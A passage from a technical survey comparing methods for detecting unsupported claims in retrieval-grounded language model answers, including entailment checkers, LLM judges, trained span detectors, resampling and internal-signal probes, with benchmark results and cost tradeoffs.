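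Small checkers did much worse on FaithBench. In a 2024 preprint, Bao and colleagues report balanced accuracies between 49% and 56% for three versions of HHEM and three of MiniCheck, where 50% is chance. GPT-4o did hardly better, at 56.3%. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which popular detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open, disagreed, so little can be inferred from these scores about accuracy on ordinary answers.

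### The details that checkers miss

AlignScore is clearly weak at detecting small changes to names. Wang and colleagues took supported claims and altered a few letters in the name of a person or organisation. AlignScore separated the altered claims from the originals with an AUROC of 64.3%, compared with 86.4% when they altered numbers and dates instead. In one example, changing "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" lowered the score only from 0.99 to 0.97.

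AlignScore could also be too sensitive to how a number is written. A claim that mountains are typically "2,000" feet high scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000" scored 0.02.

Adding altered names and numbers to the training data raised the AUROC of Wang and colleagues' own checker to 84.8% for names and 91.8% for numbers. The same procedure produced the test items and the new training examples, so the gain may be smaller on natural errors. The test of names did not include places, and near-misspellings are more like changing Joe Doe to John Doe than swapping Nashville for Baltimore.

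Checkers also overlook a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate text. On LLM-AggreFact's CNN dataset, which pairs news articles with multi-sentence summaries, one of GauntletScore's component models caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries when it judged each as a whole, while the full system caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson attribute much of the difference to checking one sentence at a time, which exposed wrong times and quantities, swapped sides and a writer whom the article never named. AI agents did this error analysis and nobody checked it, so the list of error types is only a rough guide.

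Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from splitting claims into separate facts when they averaged over datasets that mostly contain single sentences. On CNN alone, splitting raised AlignScore from 52.4% to 65.6% and GPT-4 from 66.7% to 70.1%. MiniCheck, whose training already covered claims with several facts, fell from 69.9% to 65.9%.

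## Using a language model as judge or a detector trained on labelled answers

Besides an entailment model, two other kinds of model can check a whole answer: a general language model prompted to judge it, and a detector trained on answers in which people have marked the errors. The judge needs no training data and can apply any rule that fits in a prompt, but checking each answer takes one or more calls to a large model. The detector needs thousands of labelled answers before it works at all, but it can be a small model that uses little compute per answer.

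### One verdict for the whole answer

The simplest judge reads everything once and gives one verdict. Chen and colleagues published a prompt that gives the model an article, a question and an answer, and instructs it to decide whether the article alone is enough to verify every part of the answer. The model should accept direct inferences but reject claims that go beyond reasonable inference. It reasons step by step and then picks one of two verdicts.

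Small changes to such a prompt can make the judge worse. Chen and colleagues added three examples of past mistakes, which left F1 almost unchanged on both RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. They then ran the longer prompt through an automatic prompt improver. On RAGTruth's question-answering data, the judge using the improver's prompt caught 96% of the unsupported answers, up from 86% with the plain prompt, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 48% to 37%, and F1 dropped from 0.617 to 0.538. Any change to a judge's prompt therefore needs a test on labelled answers, just as a change of model does.

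A single verdict also leaves the reader to find the error. The judge can be asked to quote the unsupported words, but this worked badly when Yu and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024. On RAGTruth++, the judge often flagged the right answers but marked the wrong words, with an F1 of 0.727 for flagging answers and only 0.081 for marking the right characters.

### Checking one claim at a time

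RT4CHART, the system that Yu and colleagues built, has the judge check small claims instead of the whole answer. By default GPT-4o mini does all the reading, in four steps:

1. **Split the answer.** The model turns each sentence into claims that make sense on their own, keeping negations, quantities, dates and expressions of doubt. It doesn't see the passages at this stage, so they can't influence how it words the claims.
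2. **Check each claim against overlapping chunks.** For every chunk of the passages, the judge returns "entailed", "contradicted" or "not in context". A single contradiction makes the claim contradicted for now. Otherwise one supporting chunk is enough.
3. **Recheck each claim against the full text.** If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that chunk, but the judge has to find the evidence again in the full text. If no chunk helped, the judge searches without a hint.
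4. **Decide on the answer.** RT4CHART flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or lacks support.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the rules of a free trial. The context has four sentences: (1) only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension, (2) only new users are eligible and they must verify their identity, (3) the trial lasts 14 days, and (4) eligible users may request one extension of seven days. The answer makes five claims. With chunks of two sentences that overlap by one, the verdicts are:

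| Claim in the answer | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not in context | Contradicted |
| Users need no verification | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not in context | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Not in context | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once, by 7 days | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context | Entailed |
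| The trial comes with priority email support | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context |

The claim about the extension depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4, and no chunk contains all three. Without the recheck, RT4CHART would have marked a correct claim as unsupported.

Checking each claim separately takes more calls than asking for a single verdict, which takes one. If every comparison is a separate call, this one-sentence answer takes 21 calls: 1 to split it into claims, 15 to compare five claims with three chunks, and 5 to recheck.

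Splitting should help with "US Airway Express flies to Flagstaff, Florida", because the location of Flagstaff becomes a separate claim. It does little for "There are 206 calories in a salad from McDonald's", which is already a single claim. Catching that error depends on whether the judge links 206 to the fries, and published results give some reason to doubt that it will. On the second test set that Yu and colleagues used, RT4CHART recognised only 41% of the answers that contradict their source as contradictions, though it may have flagged some of the others as unsupported.

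### RT4CHART's results

On RAGTruth++, whose labels come from Blue Guardrails, Yu and colleagues report these scores for flagging whole answers:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o mini with one prompt | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| Vectara's detector | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 |
| LettuceDetect, a trained detector | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 |

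Yu and colleagues describe this as an 83% improvement over the best baseline, Vectara's 0.424. They report the single prompt separately rather than as a baseline. The gain over that prompt is 0.049, so most of RT4CHART's lead over the other detectors comes simply from using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Vectara's detector also ran at its recommended threshold of 0.5. All its flags were correct, so a stricter standard for accepting answers would probably have raised its recall and F1.

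Checking claims has the clear benefit of locating the error. RT4CHART's character-level F1 for marking errors was 0.404, five times that of the single prompt. Its marks are still a rough guide, because it often marks a whole sentence where people marked a few words.

On the second test set, RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART reached a precision of 0.781, a recall of 0.920 and an F1 of 0.845, while Vectara's detector reached an F1 of 0.724. Yu and colleagues labelled this set themselves with the help of a language model, which may favour a detector that also relies on one. About 60% of the answers contain an error, so flagging every answer would already give an F1 of about 0.75, which is higher than Vectara's and not far below RT4CHART's. The published figures also imply that RT4CHART wrongly flagged more than a third of the supported answers.

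False alarms are hard to avoid because the rule for combining claims flags a supported answer if even one of its claims is wrongly rejected. Splitting an answer into more claims makes false alarms more likely.

A more capable judge does not solve the problem. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a larger open model, F1 on RAGTruth++ rose from 0.776 to 0.887 and recall reached 98%. On RAGTruth-Enhance, F1 fell from 0.845 to 0.795. Recall there was 99%, but precision was only 0.663, which implies that GLM-4.7 wrongly flagged roughly three-quarters of the supported answers. GLM-4.7 seems to have applied a stricter standard that suited one set of labels and not the other, although the team calls the results broadly stable across models.

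On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART reached an F1 of 0.74 to 0.78 with chunks of 15 sentences, and 0.83 to 0.84 with chunks of 25 or 35. With the default of 25, most contexts in RAGTruth's question-answering part probably fit into a single chunk, because they average only 1,300 characters. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how the method handles long documents. Yu and colleagues also found that RT4CHART misses changes in certainty, such as when the answer states a tentative claim as fact. It also raises false alarms when the context repeats or contradicts itself, both of which are common in retrieved passages.

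Checking the 2,675 answers cost $27.93, or about one cent per answer.

### Training a detector to label tokens

A token-level detector reads the question, the passages and the answer together and gives each token of the answer a probability $p_i$ of being unsupported. The training labels come from marked spans, with $y_i = 1$ for a token inside a span and $y_i = 0$ for any other. Training adjusts the model to reduce

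$$L = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

where the sum covers only the answer's tokens. In "US Airway Express flies to Flagstaff, Florida", every token would have the label 0 except those in "Florida". Neighbouring tokens above a threshold form a span, and one span is enough to flag the answer.

In RAGTruth, an early reference point, Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to write out the unsupported phrases in an answer. The model reached an answer-level F1 of 78.7%, compared with 63.4% for a prompted GPT-4. Many researchers concluded from this result that training beats prompting, but it compares a specialised model with a general one from 2023.

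LettuceDetect (2025) labels tokens instead of generating text. It uses ModernBERT, a network that reads a text all at once. The large version has about one-thirtieth as many parameters as Llama-2-13B and reaches an F1 of 79.2% on RAGTruth, so locating errors evidently doesn't require a model that can generate text.

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer detector, trained from Qwen3.5-2B by a team that included two of LettuceDetect's developers. It lists unsupported phrases with a category for each, and can read about 32,000 tokens at a time. Its answer-level F1 on RAGTruth is 81.8%, below the 83.9% that a model called RAG-HAT reached in 2024. Progress on this measure has therefore been slow, perhaps partly because of errors in RAGTruth's original labels.

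The answer-level score doesn't show how often these detectors mark the wrong words. The Qwen detector's span-level F1 on the same RAGTruth answers is only 57.4%. If a detector marks the price in the parking answer when the error is the airport, it gets full credit at the answer level, because the answer does contain an error, but none at the span level. The span-level score is therefore the relevant one for correcting answers rather than just blocking them.

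Kovács and colleagues also built 74,285 training and test examples without human annotators. For half of them, a language model replaced a few words in a correct answer, and the software recorded exactly where. The labels are precise, but the errors are artificial. The detector's span-level F1 was 86.6% on examples made this way from software documentation and 81.7% on those from Wikipedia pages, far above its score on RAGTruth's natural errors. A large prompted model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 66% on both. Part of the trained detector's lead probably comes from training on thousands of errors that the same process produced.

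### Linking each word to its evidence

A label on "Florida" does not tell the reader which part of the passage to check. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained a version of ModernBERT that finds the error and the relevant evidence together. It hides one token of the answer, reads the passages along with the rest of the answer, and produces a vector $m$ for the gap. It then compares $m$ with the vector $d_i$ of every token in the passages:

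$$c = \max_i \cos(m, d_i)$$

A supported word should be easy to recover from the passages, so its $c$ should be high. The detector flags a token if $c$ is below 0.68 and returns the most similar passage token as evidence. In one example, an answer applies a disability law to employers with "twenty" or more employees. The detector flags "twenty" and returns "four" from the passage, which gives the range as four to fifteen.

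The table gives span-level scores on RAGTruth's question-answering data.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 66.9% | 62.1% | 64.4% |
| Evidence alignment | 40.9% | 82.7% | 54.8% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 35.6% | 39.8% |

The high recall of evidence alignment comes almost entirely from unsupported additions. It caught 88% of the text in evident additions but only 14% of the text in evident conflicts. Missing conflicts barely lowers its overall recall, because they make up less than 8% of the marked text. The method misses them because a passage that contradicts an answer usually contains something very similar to it, so $c$ is high. It would probably catch the unsupported "Florida" but miss the conflicting "206".

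The evidence the detector offers is more useful. One of the researchers examined 588 supported words and judged that it had pointed to the exact evidence or a relevant sentence for 77% of them. The detector is slow because the model has to process the passages again for every token of the answer.

### Trained detectors on unfamiliar data

A detector trained on RAGTruth has an advantage when it is also tested on RAGTruth. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) measures how much of that advantage remains on other datasets. It converts six human-labelled datasets, with 6,461 test answers, to a common format and compares trained detectors with GPT-5-mini, prompted to list the unsupported text. The table shows span-level F1 for some parts of the benchmark.

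| Test data | Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | LettuceDetect | Prompted GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, question answering | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.603 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.541 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.387 |
| Mu-SHROOM, open questions | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.642 |
| FAVABench, open questions | 0.327 | 0.242 | 0.260 |

The trained detectors lead on RAGTruth and mostly fall behind elsewhere. FaithBench is the fairest of the unfamiliar tests here. The models in Mu-SHROOM and FAVABench answered without passages, and Huang and Lane retrieved evidence afterwards, so those answers differ from answers written from passages.

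The scores on RAGTruth make the detectors look better than they are. Huang and Lane calculate F1 for each answer and average the results, apparently giving full marks when a detector flags nothing in an answer without marked errors. Chen and colleagues' published figures imply that only about 18% of RAGTruth's question-answering test answers have a marked error. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore score about 0.82, well above GPT-5-mini and almost level with LettuceDetect. Because these scores are averaged per answer, none of them are comparable with the span-level scores in the studies above, which pool the characters of all answers.

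Much of what a detector learns from RAGTruth may therefore be how rarely to flag text. A detector trained on PsiloQA, a dataset in which 96% of training examples contain errors, flagged so much supported text that it scored 0.072 on RAGTruth's question answering. Training data should match the monitored system's answers in error rate as well as in subject and style.

GPT-5-mini's weakness is imprecise boundaries. Its predictions at least partly overlapped 75% of the spans that people had marked across the benchmark, but when it marked too much, it added 23 words on average. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the human labels. Nobody checked those classifications by hand, so the true share could be quite different.

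### A judge and a fine-tuned model on TRIVIA+

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues compared a language model judge with a trained detector on the same answers. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the single-verdict prompt, and the detector was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned separately for each dataset. The scores are answer-level F1.

| Test data | Judge | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, question answering | 0.617 | 0.671 |
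| TRIVIA+, all answers | 0.694 | 0.663 |
| TRIVIA+, context under 1,000 characters | 0.712 | 0.725 |
| TRIVIA+, 1,000 to 5,000 characters | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| TRIVIA+, over 5,000 characters | 0.621 | 0.504 |

On RAGTruth, the fine-tuned model caught fewer of the unsupported answers than the judge (70% against 86%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (64% against 48%).

The overall difference on TRIVIA+ is too small to show which model is better, given a test set of 645 answers. The models differ much more clearly on long contexts. Flagging every long-context answer would score 0.43, so the fine-tuned model gained little from its training there. This is probably partly because Chen and colleagues left out the longest 16% of its training examples due to their length. They also chose its threshold on the test data, so its scores on new data may be even lower.

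Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and this version of Mistral-7B from 2023, so the table is better evidence about the two approaches than about what a judge can do now. Tests with newer judges use other data and give mixed results. GPT-5-mini adapted to unfamiliar datasets better than the trained detectors did, and GLM-4.7 caught nearly every error but raised many false alarms. On answers about program code, Kovács and colleagues found that Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 2026 model with 550 billion parameters, reached a span-level F1 of only 0.22, against 0.60 for their small trained detector. The judge kept applying the wrong rule, flagging correct new code because the supplied files did not yet contain it. A better prompt only partly fixed this.

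### Reasoning and the limit on false alarms

Letting a judge reason before it answers usually makes it more accurate. In Huang and Lane's tests, reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's average span-level F1 from 0.425 to 0.498. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, gained twice as much.

The results change when a system can tolerate very few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 1% of supported answers, then measured how many unsupported ones it still caught. The table shows their results for Lynx-8B, a version of Llama 3 trained to detect unsupported answers. The figures without reasoning are calculated from the differences they report.

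| Lynx-8B | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 71.9% | 83.0% |
| Recall with at most 1% false alarms | 46.5% | 35.4% |

These thresholds apply to the probability that the model gives to the verdict "FAIL" instead of "PASS". Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning at different points and found that this probability moves towards 0 or 1 as the reasoning gets longer, even when the verdict is wrong. Reasoning leads to fewer wrong verdicts, but those that remain have probabilities close to 0 or 1. If a supported answer has a 99% probability of "FAIL", a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging it also misses many real errors. Without reasoning, wrong verdicts tend to have middling probabilities, so a threshold can better separate them from correct ones.

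One exception is CovidQA, a set of medical questions, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, because reasoning already left it with very few false alarms. Averaging the two scores raised this to 79.2%, and across the datasets the average generally matched, at least roughly, or beat the better mode. Averaging requires running the model twice and access to its token probabilities. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is a poor substitute. In the team's tests on harmful content, that method caught nothing at the 1% limit on several datasets.

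HaluEval, whose errors a model wrote on request, also raises these averages considerably. On the RAGTruth part of the test, Lynx-8B with reasoning caught only 6.9% of the unsupported answers when false alarms were limited to 1%, and 32.5% when they were limited to 5%. Under a very strict limit on false alarms, a detector may catch almost no natural errors.

### Choosing between them

At about a cent per answer, RT4CHART would cost $104 for 10,000 answers and $10,400 for a million. A single-verdict judge makes fewer calls, so it costs less with the same model. The main cost of a trained detector is its labels. If two annotators each spend five minutes per answer on 5,000 answers, at RAGTruth's rate of $25 an hour, the labels cost about $20,800, as much as two million checks with RT4CHART. Below that volume, a judge is probably cheaper. Using a detector that someone else trained avoids the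 labelling cost, but SHAM-Bench suggests that such a detector may do badly on answers unlike those it was trained on.

For short passages like those in RAGTruth, a detector trained on similar answers does at least as well as the 2024 judge and runs on a much smaller model. For contexts over 5,000 characters, a judge did better in the TRIVIA+ results. Few studies have tested whether checking claims against chunks helps further at that length.

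The choice of method depends on which kind of error does more harm. When a missed error could injure someone, claim-by-claim checking is the better choice, provided that people have time to read what it flags. If RT4CHART performed as it did on RAGTruth-Enhance, but only 1,000 of 10,000 answers were unsupported, it would catch about 920 of them and raise more than 3,000 false alarms. That many false alarms would make a system useless if it blocked flagged answers automatically. A trained detector that flags sparingly, or a judge run without reasoning at a strict threshold, would suit such a system better. On RAGTruth++, 92% of LettuceDetect's flags were correct, but it missed more than three-quarters of the unsupported answers.

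Running a trained detector on every answer and sending only the flagged ones to a judge saves money and removes some false alarms. This method cannot recover errors that the detector missed, so the detector's threshold has to be loose enough to flag doubtful answers.

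## Reading the answering model's own signals

Some methods look for warning signs in the model that wrote the answer, whereas judges and trained detectors check the finished answer. These methods either ask the model the same question again or read its internal activity as it writes.

### Asking the same question again

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that a model's answers stay consistent across repeated samples when it has learned a fact, but vary when it invents one. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

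SelfCheckGPT draws $N$ further answers to the same question, with some randomness, and compares each sentence of the original answer with all of them. One version uses an entailment model and averages the probability of contradiction:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{z_C}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_C}}$$

Here $z_E$ and $z_C$ are the entailment model's scores for entailment and contradiction, with the $n$th new answer as the premise and sentence $i$ as the hypothesis. The formula leaves out the neutral label. If the original answer has "Flagstaff, Florida" and the new answers have only "Flagstaff", the new answers neither entail nor contradict the state, and the result depends on which of two weak scores is larger.

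Semantic entropy uses the same idea but compares meanings across all the answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, describe how it groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. If group $c$ has probability $p(c)$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

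It is 0 when every answer has the same meaning and rises as the answers diverge.

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style articles that GPT-3 had written from memory, with 20 further samples for each. People labelled the 1,908 sentences in the articles and found errors in 73% of them. Because GPT-3 had no supplied passages, the test shows whether resampling can expose gaps in a model's memory, but not whether it can detect a misread passage.

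### Why resampling can fail on passage-grounded answers

A model that misreads a passage may misread it the same way every time. Suppose a model reads "bna" as Baltimore's airport in all ten attempts. The ten answers have the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is 0 and the wrong answer looks reliable.

Now suppose the model reads the advertisement correctly. Five answers give the off-site rate of $10.50, three give the $24.00 rate for valet parking at the airport, and two give both. The passage supports all ten, but their entropy is about 1.03 (using natural logarithms), so a detector would rate them as riskier than the wrong answers. Longer answers can vary even more without being wrong, because each can include different facts from the passages.

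Tests on answers based on supplied passages confirm that the signal is weak. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) drew 20 new answers for each original one. They used the human-labelled question-answering part of RAGTruth and CoQA, a set of conversational questions about supplied texts. The table gives AUROC scores.

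| Answering model | SelfCheckGPT, RAGTruth | Semantic entropy, RAGTruth | SelfCheckGPT, CoQA | Semantic entropy, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Both methods are useful on CoQA, so resampling can still help when the model is given a text. Answer length is a likely reason for the difference. Bazarova and colleagues observe that signals of every kind get weaker as answers get longer, because the invented words make up a smaller share of the answer. On the RAGTruth questions, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word did slightly better than SelfCheckGPT (0.62 to 0.68) without generating any new answers.

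### SelfCheckGPT in the May 2026 comparison

On RAGTruth's question-answering test set, Chen and colleagues report a precision of 0.21, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.34 for SelfCheckGPT. The method reached that recall by flagging about 4.5 times as many answers as contained hallucinations.

Let $p$ be the share of answers that are unsupported. SelfCheckGPT caught $0.938p$ of all answers. Only 20.9% of its flags were right, so it flagged $0.938p / 0.209$, or about $4.49p$, of which $3.55p$ were false alarms. It also missed $0.062p$. Its accuracy was 35.8%, so mistakes make up the other 64.2%:

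$$3.55p + 0.062p = 0.642 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.18$$

About 18% of these test answers were therefore unsupported, compared with 29.1% in the question-answering part as a whole. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of $2 \times 0.18 / 1.18$, or about 0.30, only slightly below SelfCheckGPT's 0.34. SelfCheckGPT flagged about 80% of the answers, including roughly 77% of the supported ones. Tuning the threshold for F1 partly explains this, but the AUROC was also low, at 0.58.

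The six RAGTruth models wrote the original answers, but a model listed as GPT-4-mini wrote the three new ones for each question, so this was not strictly a self-check. Using a second model can help if it reads the passages better than the first. On TRIVIA+, where two smaller open models wrote about two-thirds of the answers, SelfCheckGPT with new answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an AUROC of 0.80, slightly above the prompted judge.

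With the same Claude model, the AUROC on RAGTruth was still only 0.59. The kind of error probably explains much of the gap. On TRIVIA+, the version with GPT-4-mini caught 87% of the contradictions but only 59% of the details not in the passage. Most of RAGTruth's errors are unsupported additions, and a new answer can leave these out without contradicting them.

### ReDeEP

A detector can examine how the model produced each word, without generating new answers. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, including those in the retrieved passage. It also has a feed-forward network, which is thought to hold much of what the model learned in training. Both add their output to a vector (a list of numbers) that passes from layer to layer. The final version of this vector determines the probabilities for the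 next token.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measure the two contributions separately. The external context score estimates how much a token owes to the passage. For head $h$ in layer $l$, ReDeEP takes the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention and averages their final vectors to get $e$. It then compares $e$ with the final vector $x_t$ of the token being checked:

$$E_t^{l,h} = \cos(e, x_t)$$

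The score is high if the token's meaning is close to that of the passage text the head was attending to.

The parametric knowledge score estimates how much a feed-forward network changed the prediction. ReDeEP converts the running vector into next-token probabilities just before and just after the network in layer $l$, and measures the difference between the two:

$$P_t^{l} = \text{JSD}\left(q_{\text{before}}^{l} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}}^{l}\right)$$

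JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. ReDeEP combines the scores by subtraction:

$$H_t = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_t^{l} - \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_t^{l,h}$$

$A$ is a set of heads that tend to copy, $F$ is a set of later layers whose networks add stored knowledge, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. An answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores. A second version compares whole chunks of the answer and passage and usually works better.

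If a Llama model had written AnswerBART's answers, ReDeEP should be better at catching "Florida" than "206". Nothing in the published passage resembles "Florida", so its external score should be low. But the model can copy "206" from the sentence about fries, which would give it a high external score and a low knowledge score. The formula measures whether the model used the passage, so it can miss a figure that the model copied from the passage but attached to the wrong thing.

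The evidence for the mechanism is reasonable. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher average external scores on supported answers than on unsupported ones. Sun and colleagues also disturbed the copying heads and amplified the knowledge layers, which reduced the probability of supported answers much more than doing the same to other heads and layers. These components clearly matter for writing supported answers, though the experiment doesn't show that they caused any particular error. Further analysis found that the heads usually attended to the right text and the model lost the information afterwards.

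### ReDeEP's results

Sun and colleagues tested ReDeEP on answers written from supplied text, using RAGTruth's human labels. The chunk version reached an AUROC of 0.75 with Llama-2-7B and 0.82 with Llama-2-13B. Chen and colleagues ran it again with the 7B model on three sets of answers:

| Answers checked with Llama-2-7B | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 RAGTruth answers that Llama-2-7B wrote | 0.75 | 0.72 |
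| All 2,700 RAGTruth test answers | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| All 645 TRIVIA+ test answers | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The first row reproduces the original result. AUROC barely falls in the second row, so the lower F1 probably comes more from a lower share of errors than from worse detection. These RAGTruth answers include summaries and descriptions of businesses, so the F1 of 0.63 is not comparable with SelfCheckGPT's 0.34. The third row shows a real failure. About 35% of the TRIVIA+ answers are unsupported, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.52.

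One reason is length. ReDeEP stores how strongly every token attends to every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the memory needed. On a graphics card with 95 GB of memory, 14% of the TRIVIA+ answers were too long to process with the 7B model and 22% with the 13B model. Chen and colleagues gave these a neutral score of 0.5. But the other 86% got real scores with the 7B model, so the memory limit can't be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that Llama wrote none of the TRIVIA+ answers.

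ReDeEP may be weaker on question answering than its RAGTruth scores suggest. In tests by Bazarova and colleagues, its AUROC fell from 0.68 on the whole corpus to 0.54 on question answering with Llama-2-7B, and from 0.77 to 0.62 with Llama-2-13B. Errors are less common in question answering than in the corpus as a whole, so a detector can raise its overall AUROC just by scoring different kinds of text differently, which doesn't help someone who only has to judge answers to questions.

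Bazarova and colleagues, who reported these results, developed a competing detector, TOHA. It treats tokens as points, places them closer together when the attention between them is stronger, and measures how far the answer lies from the prompt. TOHA reached 0.65 to 0.76 on the RAGTruth questions and needs only about 50 labelled answers to choose its attention heads. The team noticed that some of these heads attend strongly to the first token of the input in unsupported answers. Copying heads are known to do this when there is nothing to copy.

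### LUMINA

ReDeEP's users have to choose the heads and layers again for each model and dataset. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, avoid this by measuring the effect of the passages from outside. LUMINA runs the model over the finished answer twice, once with the retrieved passages $r$ and once with unrelated passages $r'$, and compares the probabilities for each next token:

$$E_t = \text{MMD}^2\left(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r),\; p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r')\right)$$

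MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance that gives less weight to shifts in probability between words with similar meanings than between unrelated words. A large distance suggests that the retrieved passages shaped the token. After "Flagstaff,", a model would probably predict a state with either the retrieved passages or unrelated ones, so the distance would be small. For "206", the distance would be large, because unrelated passages would not lead the model to write that number. LUMINA therefore probably shares ReDeEP's weakness with misattributed figures.

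For stored knowledge, LUMINA converts the running vector into token probabilities at every layer and checks how early the model settles on its most likely next token. If it settles only in the last layers, the knowledge score $I_t$ is high. The two scores combine as

$$H_t = \lambda I_t - (1 - \lambda) E_t$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ by default, and the answer's score is again the average over its tokens.

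Yeh and colleagues checked that both scores behave as their names suggest. They tested four predictions, including that the external score would be higher with passages than without them and the knowledge score lower. All four held for four models. But the predictions concern averages over more than 65,000 tokens, so they don't show that the score for a single word is reliable. A model might also settle late because the passage takes some reasoning to interpret, and many of LUMINA's unexplained errors occurred on tasks that require more reasoning.

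The table gives AUROC on all of RAGTruth. Each model checks its own answers.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 new answers | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Next-token uncertainty | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| LUMINA | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

LUMINA scores clearly higher than ReDeEP with Llama-2-13B and about the same with the two newer models. With Mistral-7B, a plain average of next-token uncertainty does almost as well as either method. These scores all mix question answering with other tasks, so they may overstate performance on questions, as ReDeEP's do.

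On HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, LUMINA did much better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. The answering models had the relevant article, but GPT-4o produced the labels, which people then verified. The test is also very small. The published precision and recall are consistent with 79 answers per model, 10 to 20 of them unsupported.

LUMINA averages its scores over tokens, which can hide a single invented detail in a long answer, just as averaging sentence scores can. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 of LUMINA's misses, and it attributed 64% to summaries where mostly faithful text kept the overall score low. Ranking the tokens by score might help, but in the published tests LUMINA was evaluated only on whole answers.

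### Probes for invented entities

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors directly. Obeso and colleagues trained one to recognise invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. In its simplest form, it turns the vector $h_t$ from a late layer into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, so one suspicious token is enough to flag it. This avoids the dilution that affects LUMINA. The calculation adds almost no computation to that needed to write the answer.

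With Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long factual answers, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A stronger version, which also adjusts the model slightly, reached 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real entities, it caught 72% of the invented ones.

These results don't carry over directly to passage-grounded answers, because the models wrote from memory and the labels record whether the content is true, not whether a passage supports it. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels by searching the web. One person checked 50 of them and agreed with 84%. In a test with 904 errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia text, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

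A probe of this kind might flag "Florida" because it is false, but it would probably accept "Arizona" because it is true, even when no passage mentions the state. It is also poorly suited to catching the wrong airport and the 206 calories. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors state a false relation between real entities, so there is no invented entity to detect, and that they did not try to detect contradictions of a supplied source.

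Probes can also be trained on passage-grounded answers. Yeh and colleagues trained an older probe, SAPLMA, on RAGTruth's human labels and found AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.83 across three models. It beat LUMINA only with Mistral-7B. SAPLMA reads the vector of the answer's last token, so it scores the whole answer and cannot locate the invented word.

### Access to the model

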